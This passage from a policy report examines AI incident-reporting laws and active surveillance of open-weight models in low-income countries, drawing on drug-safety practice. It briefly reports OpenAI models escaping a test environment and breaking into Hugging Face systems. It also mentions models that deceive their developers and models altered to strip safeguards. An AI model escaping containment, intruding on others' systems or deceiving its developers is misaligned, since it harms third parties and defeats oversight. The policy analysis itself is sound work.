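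Article 55 sets no fixed reporting deadline, but the EU's Code of Practice does for developers that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved it, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also watch the news, research papers and incident databases, and give users and downstream developers a clear way to tell them about incidents. The Code covers near misses only weakly, because a developer has to report one only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event materially undermines its own safety justification for the model.

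The Code is voluntary, but Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that the AI Act still binds developers that do not sign. They can show compliance in another way. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*.

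### How the EU duties treat open-weight developers

The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some of its documentation requirements, but not models with systemic risk. Developers of those models must therefore comply with Article 55 even if they publish the weights.

Most open-weight models fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations because they are small. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ operations, about a twelfth of the threshold. The largest version of Llama 3.1 exceeds the threshold, at roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵, but the small versions that a clinic could afford to run are far below it. A Swahili model that fits on a phone is smaller still. The models that people in poorer countries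 are most likely to download are therefore the ones whose developers are least likely to have to report incidents.

Open-weight developers have also disagreed over whether to sign the Code. By 30 July 2025, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, which all publish open-weight models, had committed to sign, as had Microsoft and Anthropic. Meta refused, according to the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, which does not mention Alibaba or DeepSeek. The refusal matters in Africa because GovGuide and several of the health models described earlier are built on Meta's Llama models.

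The Future of Life Institute cites Chinese rules from 2023 that require providers of generative AI services, including DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba, to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities. These rules are mainly about controlling information, and the reports go to Chinese officials, so they offer little to a Ugandan farmer who gets bad advice from Qwen. Z.AI also told the institute that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, but this helps only with copies that Z.AI runs itself.

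### California, New York and the Hugging Face incident

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to eTrade for all, and contains all four parts of a duty. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

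SB 53 is nearly useless for the harms discussed here because of what triggers its duty to report. The duty covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Open weights are free to download, so nobody needs unauthorised access to them, and bad advice about storing vaccines fits none of the other categories.

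New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the Act does not equip the state to monitor open models effectively, and warn that it gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Californian officials said the incident did not meet their threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.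 GovAI adds that EU law does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to share the lessons routinely.

OpenAI was running these models itself and could inspect what they had done. If a law can miss an incident like this, it will probably also miss a few bad answers from a modified model on a server in Kano.

### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host none of the leading AI developers. These include Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, India and Brazil, as well as much richer places such as Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU. The study did not cover the United States or China. The researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

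Of 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting of serious AI incidents, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Of the other eight, three under EU law carry fines, two Brazilian provisions carry a corrective order, and one Indian provision removes a platform's legal protection. The last two, also Indian, are designed to separate reporting from punishment.

Only three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence: Articles 73 and 75(1a) of the AI Act, and a Brazilian resolution on the use of generative AI in the courts. Article 55 does not qualify because "without undue delay" does not set a specific deadline. The following table applies the same two criteria to a wider selection of rules.

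| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence of not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incident | No fixed period | Fine |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Fine |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state | Critical safety incident | 15 days or 24 hours | Civil penalty |
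| Brazil, court resolution | Judicial bodies, to another state body | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective order |
| India, 2026 platform rules | Online platforms, to the appropriate authority | Content involving an offence that another law makes reportable | None | Loss of legal protection |
| South Korea, financial guidelines | Financial companies, to their supervisor | AI incident that could threaten the financial system | "Immediately" | None |
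| Kenya, national strategy | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | None | None |

Nine of the 27 provisions place the duty to report on a provider, the organisation that built the model or system. Only three of the nine are binding and in force, and all three are EU law. A provider therefore has no binding duty to report a serious AI incident in any of the non-EU jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied.

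Eight jurisdictions have no reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Switzerland and Canada are rich, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Nigeria's only relevant text is a digital economy bill that covers assessing and testing AI but not reporting incidents, so passing it would not create a reporting duty. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 and had nothing else that met the study's criteria.

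Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, dated February 2026, was still in committee at the end of July. It would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the bill would also require incident reports. Their discussion lists it among the bills that would, but the only Kenyan reporting provision in their findings is a promise in the 2025 national strategy to create a reporting channel, which the government had not yet set up.

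India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 take a different approach, proposing a national incident database to which people can report without fear of penalty. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India also recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" towards financial firms that disclose problems promptly. This thinking resembles NASA's in aviation, and Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that treats the lack of a penalty as a deliberate choice. The database was still a proposal at the end of July 2026. India also keeps compulsory reporting for online platforms and for cyber incidents, so the penalty-free database would supplement legal duties.

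These counts may understate what happens in practice. Schwab and colleagues read documents and did not observe whether anyone complied. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the Emirates that ignores central bank guidance risks its licence. The study also leaves out laws that do not single out this kind of AI. Kenya's Data Protection Act, for example, requires organisations to notify the data commissioner of certain breaches within 72 hours, whether or not AI was involved. But the sample contains none of the poorest countries, and Niger and Uganda are unlikely to have more AI reporting law than Kenya.

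### Borrowing a channel that already exists

A country without an AI law often still has a cyber incident team, a financial supervisor, a data protection authority and a health regulator, each of which receives compulsory reports. Schwab and colleagues found eight AI reporting provisions that use such channels. One of India's provisions adds AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report to the country's computer emergency response team within six hours.

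This approach suits a poor regulator because most of the expensive work is already done. The supervisor knows which companies it oversees, has legal power over them and has staff who open the reports. It can usually issue guidance without waiting for parliament. The companies know whom to contact and have some reason to stay on good terms with the supervisor. Even a recommendation can have some effect. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the national consumer agency recommended it, although industry resisted at first.

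The drawback is that each channel keeps its original trigger. A data protection authority wants to hear about leaked data and a financial supervisor about suspicious payments, so a serious AI failure that causes neither may go to nobody. Applying the usual triggers to some plausible harms gives roughly this result:

| Harm | Likely recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice persuades someone to send mobile money | Financial supervisor | Suspected fraud |
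| A clinic's chatbot exposes patients' messages | Data protection authority | Leak of personal data |
| Criminals use an altered model to break into a ministry's network | Cyber incident team | Security breach |
| A chatbot recommends the wrong dose and a child falls ill | Probably nobody | No leak, breach or suspicious payment |
| A farmer loses a crop after following bad advice | Probably nobody | No regulator treats the advice as a product |
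| A welfare system wrongly marks poor families as high-risk | Probably nobody | The software worked as its makers intended |

The harms that existing reporting channels cover are mostly frauds and attacks, which already dominate the African entries in the incident databases. Using these channels will therefore add detail about harms people already notice, but do much less to reveal those that are harder to notice.

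Regulators can change what must be reported without building a new reporting system. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when their suspicion involves generative AI or a deepfake. The reports go through the existing system, and officials can later pick out the ones that concern AI. A health ministry could likewise tell clinics that harmful advice from software is a reportable event.

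Even then, four regulators might each hold a few reports about the same model without knowing that the others do. Some financial rules require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause, but Schwab and colleagues found no equivalent in any of the AI instruments. None of the 27 provisions creates a body to combine reports from different companies, models or deployments. A country that borrows several channels would need to assign someone the small task of copying the AI reports into one list.

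### Who can report what the developer cannot see

A legal duty to report that falls only on the developer of an open-weight model may produce few reports, however large the fine, because the developer can't see how the model is used after release.

Matias and Zhang reply that reporting should cover the whole supply chain. Sidhu and colleagues add that signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud companies, downstream developers and the applications that use a model, so no single organisation sees them all. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Even companies that run their own models therefore rely heavily on people to report incidents.

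Reporting duties should start with the deployer, because it holds the messages and is usually within the regulator's reach. A sensible duty would require Jacaranda, for example, to report serious harm to the health ministry, send the technical details to the model's developer, and record which model and version produced each answer. Such a record would clear up the confusion over whether PROMPTS was running on Llama or Gemma at the time.

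A cloud host can report less because it knows which customer rented a machine but often does not know what the customer's model told a patient. Routinely inspecting health messages would create a serious privacy problem. Lawmakers could more reasonably require the host to preserve records when a regulator asks and to pass complaints on to the customer.

A model hub such as Hugging Face cannot see conversations either, but it can reach the people who adapt models. If a tester found that a Swahili health model gave dangerous answers, the hub could put a warning on the model's page and notify the makers of derivatives that list it as their base. The model's developer would then have a duty to investigate the reports it received and to tell regulators in every country where it knows the model is in use. The Code of Practice already requires its signatories to accept reports from downstream developers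 and users.

Extending duties along the chain answers much of the objection but creates new difficulties. If the duty begins when a deployer becomes aware of harm, the deployer can avoid the duty by not looking for harm or by deleting its records. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and testing legal protection for those that report early and candidly. Its proposals concern the largest developers, but both would make sense for deployers. A small charity could not manage as much paperwork as a bank, so its rules would have to be short, perhaps the six-question form and a requirement to keep messages for a fixed period.

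Some uses have no responsible organisation that could be required to report harm. If a man runs a small model on his own phone and it harms him, he is the user, the deployer and the victim, so a duty to report won't help him. Criminals won't report themselves either. Matias and Zhang cite research from the University of Toronto showing that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Reports of such a worm would have to come from its victims.

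Jurisdiction over foreign companies remains a problem, but public contracts can partly solve it. A Japanese procurement guideline already includes an incident-reporting provision for companies that supply generative AI to the government. Kenyan counties, which help pay for PROMPTS, could add a similar clause to their agreements without waiting for the AI bill. Jacaranda could ask its own suppliers for the same clause.

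### Whether EU duties protect people elsewhere

A country that cannot regulate Meta or Google might hope that the EU will do it for everyone. Foreign companies often changed their products worldwide to comply with EU privacy law, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Iradukunda, who compiled the African incident figures, argued in October 2025 that something similar could happen with AI. As Schwab and colleagues summarise her reasoning, companies that sign the Code of Practice will tend to apply its safety measures everywhere, because the measures apply to the model itself and building a different model for each market is expensive.

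Christoph argued the opposite in April 2026. According to the same summary, he thinks companies can split AI compliance by market, which they could not do with privacy. Under the GDPR, they rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. With AI, a company can keep the same model and change the documents around it, giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else a short notice at little extra cost. He makes a partial exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where EU rules might eventually require changes to the model itself.

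Other evidence mostly supports Christoph, although some of it is about whether governments are copying the AI Act, which is a different question. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and described Peru's burst of AI legislation as having too little oversight. This is probably an undercount, since an expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted said that Chile also has a bill whose text closely follows the EU's. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds that the Act's influence abroad looks more like countries experimenting with rules and learning from one another than like Europe setting a world standard.

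Christoph's argument seems stronger for incident reporting, because a company can file a report in Brussels without sending a copy to Nairobi. Iradukunda may well be right, however, that a safeguard built into Gemma for European reasons will reach a user in Nairobi, at least until someone removes it.

Iradukunda also suggests a more practical approach, in which a country keeps its own database of serious incidents, using the Code's categories of harm, and shares the entries with the AI Office. This would not depend on companies' goodwill. The Office can demand information from a developer, test the model itself, and order changes or withdrawal from the EU market, so a health ministry would gain indirect access to powers it lacks. She warns that the better-resourced partner in such an arrangement tends to set the agenda, and that the Office is short of resources for its existing work. The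 Office would also have little basis for demanding an incident report about the original UlizaLlama, because Llama 2 is well below the size at which Article 55 normally applies.

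## The case for searching for harm instead of waiting for reports

Voluntary and mandatory reporting both depend on somebody noticing a harm, and most people who get bad advice from a chatbot never find out that it was bad. In active surveillance, investigators choose a group of people or a system and check it for harm, whether or not anyone has complained. Its advocates argue that where few people report harms, looking in a few well-chosen places can reveal more than a nationwide reporting form.

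The health chatbot in the earlier example sends 7,000 automatic replies a day, about seven of them dangerous. If one in 500 people who receive a dangerous reply reports it (an invented figure), the authorities will receive a report about every ten weeks. A nurse who reads 100 randomly chosen replies a day will find a dangerous one about every ten days. She will also know how many harmless replies she read, so she can estimate how often the chatbot fails, which nobody can do from reports alone.

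### How drug regulators search for harm

In cohort event monitoring, health workers list everyone who takes a medicine and then ask each person what happened afterwards, including things that seem unrelated to the medicine. *Anti-malarial drug safety information obtained through routine monitoring in a rural district* (Brasseur, Vaillant and Olliaro, 2012) describes nurses and health workers doing this for a malaria treatment at five rural health facilities in Senegal over nine years.

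A sentinel site is a clinic or hospital where staff search for harm much more actively than staff elsewhere do. South African researchers used Manguzi, a rural district hospital, as one during the 2002 malaria season, according to *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden*. Staff filled in a standard questionnaire for patients with malaria, patients recently treated for it and anyone with a suspected serious reaction to the new drug. A panel of specialists then judged whether the drug could have caused each problem. To calculate a rate, the researchers divided by the number of treatment courses that local clinics had handed out.

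A registry enrols people who have taken a particular medicine and records what happens to them. The Antiretroviral Pregnancy Registry does this for pregnant women on HIV drugs. It covers about 15 per cent of HIV-positive pregnant women in the United States but only about 350 women from all other countries, according to *Inclusion of pregnant women in antiretroviral drug research*. The WHO piloted a pregnancy registry in Brazil, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania in 2010 and 2011, but few countries took it up. A registry needs clinicians with time to enrol patients, which poorer countries tend to lack.

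Cost is the usual objection to searching for harm. *Pharmacovigilance of antimalarial treatment in Africa* says actively following patients is probably the ideal method but also the least practical, because it takes so much money and labour. It suggests using districts where researchers already visit every household to record births, deaths and illness. One network of such research centres has 49 field sites in 19 low- and middle-income countries, according to *Landscape analysis of pregnancy exposure registries in low- and middle-income countries*. Eight of these districts, in Tanzania, Burkina Faso, Ghana and Mozambique, have monitored new malaria drugs together. All four countries already had national reporting systems, but *Prospective observational study to evaluate the clinical safety of the fixed-dose artemisinin-based* notes that these received very few reports.

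### Dolutegravir in Botswana

The best-known recent example of active surveillance in Africa shows that it can find a great deal, but also that early results can be badly misleading. In August 2014, researchers from Botswana and Harvard began recording every birth at eight government hospitals that handled about 45 per cent of births in Botswana. They wanted to resolve a long-standing concern that efavirenz, a common HIV drug, caused neural tube defects, in which a baby's brain or spine does not form properly.

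*Neural-Tube Defects and Antiretroviral Treatment Regimens in Botswana* (Zash, Holmes and colleagues, 2019) describes how study staff trained government midwives to examine the body surface of every baby, live or stillborn, in the same way. Research assistants copied the mother's HIV status and medicines from her records and, if she agreed, photographed any abnormality. A geneticist in Boston then reviewed the photographs without knowing what the mothers had taken.

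In May 2016, Botswana changed its standard HIV treatment from efavirenz to dolutegravir, which controls the virus better and has fewer side effects. The researchers were already recording every HIV drug that mothers took, so they had data on dolutegravir from the start, even though they had not planned to study it.

By May 2018, the WHO was about to recommend dolutegravir for most people with HIV, and the researchers agreed to analyse their data early. *Neural-Tube Defects with Dolutegravir Treatment from the Time of Conception* (Zash, Makhema and Shapiro, 2018) reported neural tube defects in 4 of 426 babies whose mothers were taking dolutegravir when they conceived, or 0.94 per cent. Among mothers taking other HIV drugs, the figure was 14 of 11,300, or 0.12 per cent. At that rate, 426 births would produce about half a case on average, and four or more cases would occur by chance about once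 in 500 times. The four mothers had given birth in three widely separated hospitals over six months, so no single hospital would have noticed a pattern.

The one-in-500 result could be a coincidence, because the researchers were following several drugs and many kinds of birth outcome, and anyone who checks enough combinations will eventually find a result this unlikely by chance. They called it a potential early signal and said they needed more data.

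Governments acted without waiting for it. European and American regulators issued warnings, Botswana advised women who wanted to become pregnant to avoid dolutegravir, and some countries withheld it from all women of childbearing age. In July 2018, the WHO said that these women could take the drug if they had reliable contraception, which many did not have. aidsmap's *Dolutegravir-based ART recommended for all* (2018) reports that women with HIV protested at that month's International AIDS Conference, saying that they, not health ministries, should make the decision.

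Meanwhile, the researchers expanded the study to 18 hospitals, covering about 72 per cent of births, and kept counting.

| Period | Babies exposed to dolutegravir at conception | Neural tube defects | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To April 2018 | 426 | 4 | 0.94% |
| May 2018 to March 2019 | 1,257 | 1 | 0.08% |
| Total to March 2019 | 1,683 | 5 | 0.30% |

The rate in the second period was the same as the rate among women without HIV over the whole study. The combined rate was still three times the 0.10 per cent for other HIV drugs, although the margin of error was wide. In July 2019, the WHO recommended dolutegravir for everyone starting HIV treatment in poorer countries, according to aidsmap's *Dolutegravir recommended for all in new World Health Organization guidelines* (2019). By 2022, the study had recorded more than 11,000 exposed pregnancies and found no detectable increase in neural tube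 defects. *Safety of Antiretroviral Exposure During Pregnancy* reports similar findings from studies in Eswatini and the United States.

The false alarm caused harm. The drug's benefits outweighed its risks, even counting the possible birth defects, according to the computer modelling in *Risks and benefits of dolutegravir-based antiretroviral drug regimens in sub-Saharan Africa*. Deborah Birx, the US global AIDS coordinator, told the journalist Rosen that "we lost two years in access". Years later, women in Latin America were still less likely than men to get the drug, according to *Persistent sex disparities in access to dolutegravir‐based antiretroviral therapy in Latin America*.

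The uncertainty lasted so long mainly because hardly anyone else was looking. *Optimizing responses to drug safety signals in pregnancy* (Mofenson, Pozniak and colleagues, 2019) calculates that ruling out even a tripling of a 0.1 per cent risk takes at least 2,000 exposed pregnancies. In early 2019, the pregnancy registry and eight other studies had fewer than 500 between them. Mofenson and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how many pregnancies to follow, and weighing a signal against the drug's benefits before changing national guidelines.

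### What active surveillance can miss

The Botswana study also could not measure some outcomes. Midwives looking at the outside of a baby could not detect heart defects, the most common type of major birth defect, and the researchers could not count pregnancies lost before 24 weeks.

Spontaneous reporting can also miss many harms, as a study of two eye medicines sold by Laboratorios Sophia, a Mexican drug company, shows. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022), written by company employees, compares spontaneous reports from across Latin America with the results of phoning patients in Peru. The 246 Peruvian patients who used the company's glaucoma drops described 94 reactions in 60 days. Over five and a half years, the company received spontaneous reports of only 75 reactions to the drops, although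 it had sold enough for 195 million days of treatment.

However, 81 per cent of the 94 reactions found by phone were eye irritation, and all 94 were mild. They were of 11 kinds, and only 3 of the reactions were missing from the product's label. The 75 reactions reported spontaneously were of 36 kinds, and 18 were moderate or severe and 19 were missing from the label. This is roughly what one would expect from a group of only 246 patients, which will probably include a case of a given reaction only if it affects at least one patient in about 80. A country that sets up active surveillance should therefore keep its open reporting channel to catch rare and unexpected harms.

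### Scanning for exposed models

The simplest way to search for open-weight models is to look for computers that offer them on the internet. Ollama is a free program for running these models on one's own computer. Normally only that computer can use it, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers* reports what security researchers at SentinelLABS found when they scanned for such computers with Censys, a company that maps the internet.

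Over 293 days they found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all sightings. Nearly half of the servers offered models that could call tools, so they could run code or operate other software as well as produce text. At least 201 servers carried standard instructions that removed the model's safety limits. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which are closely related to the models used in the African services described earlier.

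A national cyber incident team could use such a scan to learn which models are common in its country and to warn the owners of exposed servers. The team would not reach every owner, because SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind nearly a fifth of the servers. Many others were on home connections, where an IP address usually identifies an internet provider rather than a named person.

The scan also misses most of the use that matters here, because it does not include servers behind a password or firewall, other programs that run models, or phones that work offline. A hospital that has set up its system properly should not appear, so the results overrepresent careless operators. The researchers also counted servers rather than harms. A hobbyist's spare computer and a machine that advises patients look much the same from outside, and the results don't show what anyone asked a model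 or what they did with the answer.

### Watching model hubs and closed services

Model hubs are another public place to look. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

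No small regulator could monitor a whole hub. Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing which models on Hugging Face descend from which others would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and people may upload thousands of new models a day. But a Kenyan university could make a monthly list of new models whose pages mention Swahili and test the most popular ones. It would have to rely on what uploaders write on those pages, because the fingerprints and watermarks meant to identify a model do not reliably survive alteration. It would also not know which clinics, if any, had installed each model.

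Regulators can also learn from closed services, whose operators can see misuse directly. Tse and colleagues suggest using the abuse that these companies detect to infer what people may be doing with similar open-weight models. For example, if companies report that criminals are using their chatbots to write phishing messages, a financial supervisor in Ghana can warn banks to expect the same from open models. This takes little more work than reading the reports. The inference is weak, though, because criminals who choose an open model to avoid being watched may behave differently, and a closed service may receive few questions in Luganda about cassava disease. Tse and colleagues accept that such indirect methods can reveal types of misuse but do not let developers see how people use an open model, as they could if it were closed.

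### Testing repeatedly in local languages

A tester can also question a chatbot directly. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that most AI safety tests come from Western settings and may miss dangers that arise elsewhere. They focus mainly on disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost a country 5 per cent of its GDP, but their argument applies at least as well to everyday mistakes, which depend heavily on local languages, medicines and clinics. They recommend open tools, shared results and testing in tiers. One way to test in tiers would be to run cheap automatic checks on every answer and have clinicians read only the doubtful ones.

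Testers should question the finished service as well as the model underneath it. For a text-message service like PROMPTS, they could send the same questions every month to the number that patients use. This requires no powerful computer or help from the developer, and it would catch a fault introduced when the deployer changes models. If testers ask 300 questions and get no dangerous answers, the true rate of dangerous answers to questions of that kind is probably below 1 per cent.

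The choice of questions can change the result of a test. HelpMum's fine-tuning improved its maternal health answers but made its vaccination answers worse, so testers who asked only about pregnancy would have approved of the change. Testers should also keep some questions secret, because a developer could train its model on a published list. Someone senior at the service needs to know about the tests too, or nurses may spend hours trying to reach a woman the testers invented.

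### Audits and field investigation

Some harms appear only when an investigator compares a system's outputs with what happened to people. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe their firm's audit of Robot Laura, software that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. The auditors examined 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the software's warnings were right 68 per cent of the time for men but 39 per cent for women. It was also more likely to miss danger in young women. The developers of a child-welfare system in an unnamed country reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, but in use the system missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

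These were prediction systems built for one purpose, not chatbots running on open-weight models. But the firm has also carried out thirteen shorter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, including several of chatbots. The developers of one that advises farmers in Kenya and India had checked its answers carefully but had no structured defence against malicious instructions from users and no plan for handling AI incidents. The assessors published their method, so the next team can save money by reusing the questions and templates.

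The developers cooperated largely because GIZ, the German development agency supporting the projects, had arranged the assessments. Investigators without such backing have sometimes been able to examine systems by other means. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires used a published description to reconstruct a system that predicted teenage pregnancies, and found contaminated training data. In another Argentine case, the law allowed the capital's facial recognition system to search only for people on a list of fugitives. A court-ordered examination found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list.

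Field investigators start with the people affected. LibTech India, a research group, analysed tens of millions of wage payments in a rural employment programme that used India's biometric identity system, and documented delays and rejected payments by caste. Journalists can work on a smaller scale by visiting farmers or new mothers, asking to see their messages and checking the advice with an expert. They don't need access to the model, but they tend to go where they expect a story, so their findings are weak evidence of how common a problem is.

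### Cost, privacy and where to look

The methods differ in who could run them and what they are likely to miss. The judgements below are rough and are for a country with one or two capable universities and a working drug-safety centre.

| Method | Who could run it | Main expense | Privacy risk | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet scan | Cyber incident team | Technical staff | Low | Private and offline use; any harm |
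| Hub monitoring | University | Computing | Low | Who uses each model |
| Local-language tests | University or health ministry | Clinicians' time | Very low | Real users' questions |
| Audit | Outside auditor with the funder's support | Specialists and access | High | Systems nobody funds an audit of |
| Field interviews | Journalists and researchers | Travel and time | Moderate | How common the problem is |
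| Sentinel clinics | Drug-safety centre | Clinicians' time | High | Clinics outside the scheme |

Investigators learn the most about harm from the methods closest to patients, but these methods also involve the most private information. Unlike a tester, who can invent a pregnant woman's symptoms, a reviewer at a sentinel clinic reads what a real woman asked. Reviewers need a clear legal basis for reading these messages and an assurance that nobody will use them for anything else.

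Choosing which sites to monitor introduces bias. The researchers in South Africa chose Manguzi partly because it had the resources for intensive monitoring. A clinic with spare staff and reliable electricity probably also catches more of a chatbot's mistakes, so a scheme that monitored only such clinics would underestimate harm elsewhere. The Botswana study largely avoided this problem, because more than 95 per cent of births there take place in hospitals and the study covered most of them.

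Choosing sites from past complaints would be worse because it would repeat the child-welfare system's problem. Developers trained that system on data about children the authorities had already dealt with, so it directed caseworkers towards similar children and away from those the authorities had never noticed.

### A sentinel scheme for twelve clinics

Suppose nurses in 80 clinics use the same open-weight assistant to check doses and treatment advice. The national drug-safety centre picks twelve clinics at random: four in towns, four in rural areas and four where most patients speak a minority language. Each clinic's computer stores every question and answer with the date and the model version, and selects 25 exchanges at random each month. Clinic staff remove the names and send the exchanges to the centre, which receives 300 a month, along with the total number they were drawn from.

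Two clinicians separately rate each answer as safe, unhelpful or dangerous, without knowing which clinic or version it came from, and a third settles disagreements. At three minutes per answer, the two ratings take about 30 hours a month. The centre collects the exchanges weekly, and a reviewer who finds a dangerous answer phones the clinic the same day and asks the nurse whether she followed the advice. If she did not, the centre records a near miss. Nurses can also send in any answer that worried them, but staff count those separately so that they do not distort the rate.

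The chance of finding at least one dangerous answer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true rate and n is the number of exchanges. This formula assumes that the exchanges are unrelated, but nurses in one clinic tend to ask similar questions, so it overstates the chance. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of exchanges from each clinic and ρ measures how alike exchanges from the same clinic are. If ρ is 0.01, a year's 3,600 exchanges are equivalent to only about 900 unrelated ones. All the rates in this table are assumptions.

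| True rate of dangerous answers | Found within a month | Found within a year | Within a year, corrected for similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 97% | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 30% | 9% |

The scheme would therefore find common faults quickly and probably miss very rare ones. Adding clinics helps more than reading more exchanges from each. Using 24 clinics and reading half as many exchanges from each keeps the total amount of reading the same, but raises the corrected figure for a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 59 to 76 per cent.

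Detecting a change takes longer. If an update tripled the rate from 1 to 3 per cent, comparing the month before with the month after would give a statistically clear result only about 40 per cent of the time. Comparing three months on each side would raise that to about 86 per cent, before any correction for similarity.

A scheme of this size could not show statistically that the assistant was making patients sicker. If 5 per cent of patients normally return in worse condition, detecting a rise to 7 per cent would take about 2,200 patients treated with the assistant's help and 2,200 treated without it. The reviewers would instead measure bad advice, which is an earlier but less certain sign of harm.

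The centre should decide in advance how it will respond to a signal. For example, it might investigate whenever reviewers find three similar dangerous answers within three months. A signal can be checked much faster for an open-weight model than for a drug. In Botswana, researchers waited eleven months for another 1,257 exposed births, but a centre with a copy of the model could put 300 versions of the same question to it in a day. If the fault appeared again, the ministry could tell all 80 clinics to stop using the assistant for that kind of question but keep using it for others.

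## The case that monitoring after release comes too late

A health ministry can tell 80 clinics to stop using an AI assistant because it knows which clinics have it, but it cannot reach everyone else who has downloaded the same model. Some of those people may prefer the harmful version. Sceptics of monitoring conclude that a country with few inspectors should not assign them to monitor models that nobody can recall.

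### The argument from irreversibility

The sceptical case has four premises:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them.
2. Monitoring reduces harm only if somebody can act on what it finds.
3. If nobody can withdraw a model, little else will stop the harm it causes.
4. The same staff and money would prevent more harm if a country spent them on work before release or on general defences.

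A country short of staff and money should therefore put what it has into one of these alternatives. Premise 4 matters most, because a sceptic can admit that monitoring does some good and still think other measures do more.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update, but as Casper and colleagues point out, it could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

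Monitoring can also be slow. In the earlier example of a health chatbot, the authorities received a report about every ten weeks, so it would take about 30 weeks to get the three reports that a common statistical rule requires. Many users could have changed models by then, since open-weight models with advanced abilities arrive "every few weeks", according to Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025). This objection has less force against active surveillance, because a nurse who reads 100 random replies a day would find three dangerous ones in about a month.

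Özcan and colleagues come close to arguing that monitoring after release comes too late. They accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but deny that this shows the models are safe, and think waiting for clear evidence of harm could have serious consequences. However, they also warn that openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. They want more work before release, but do not suggest that governments give up monitoring to pay for it.

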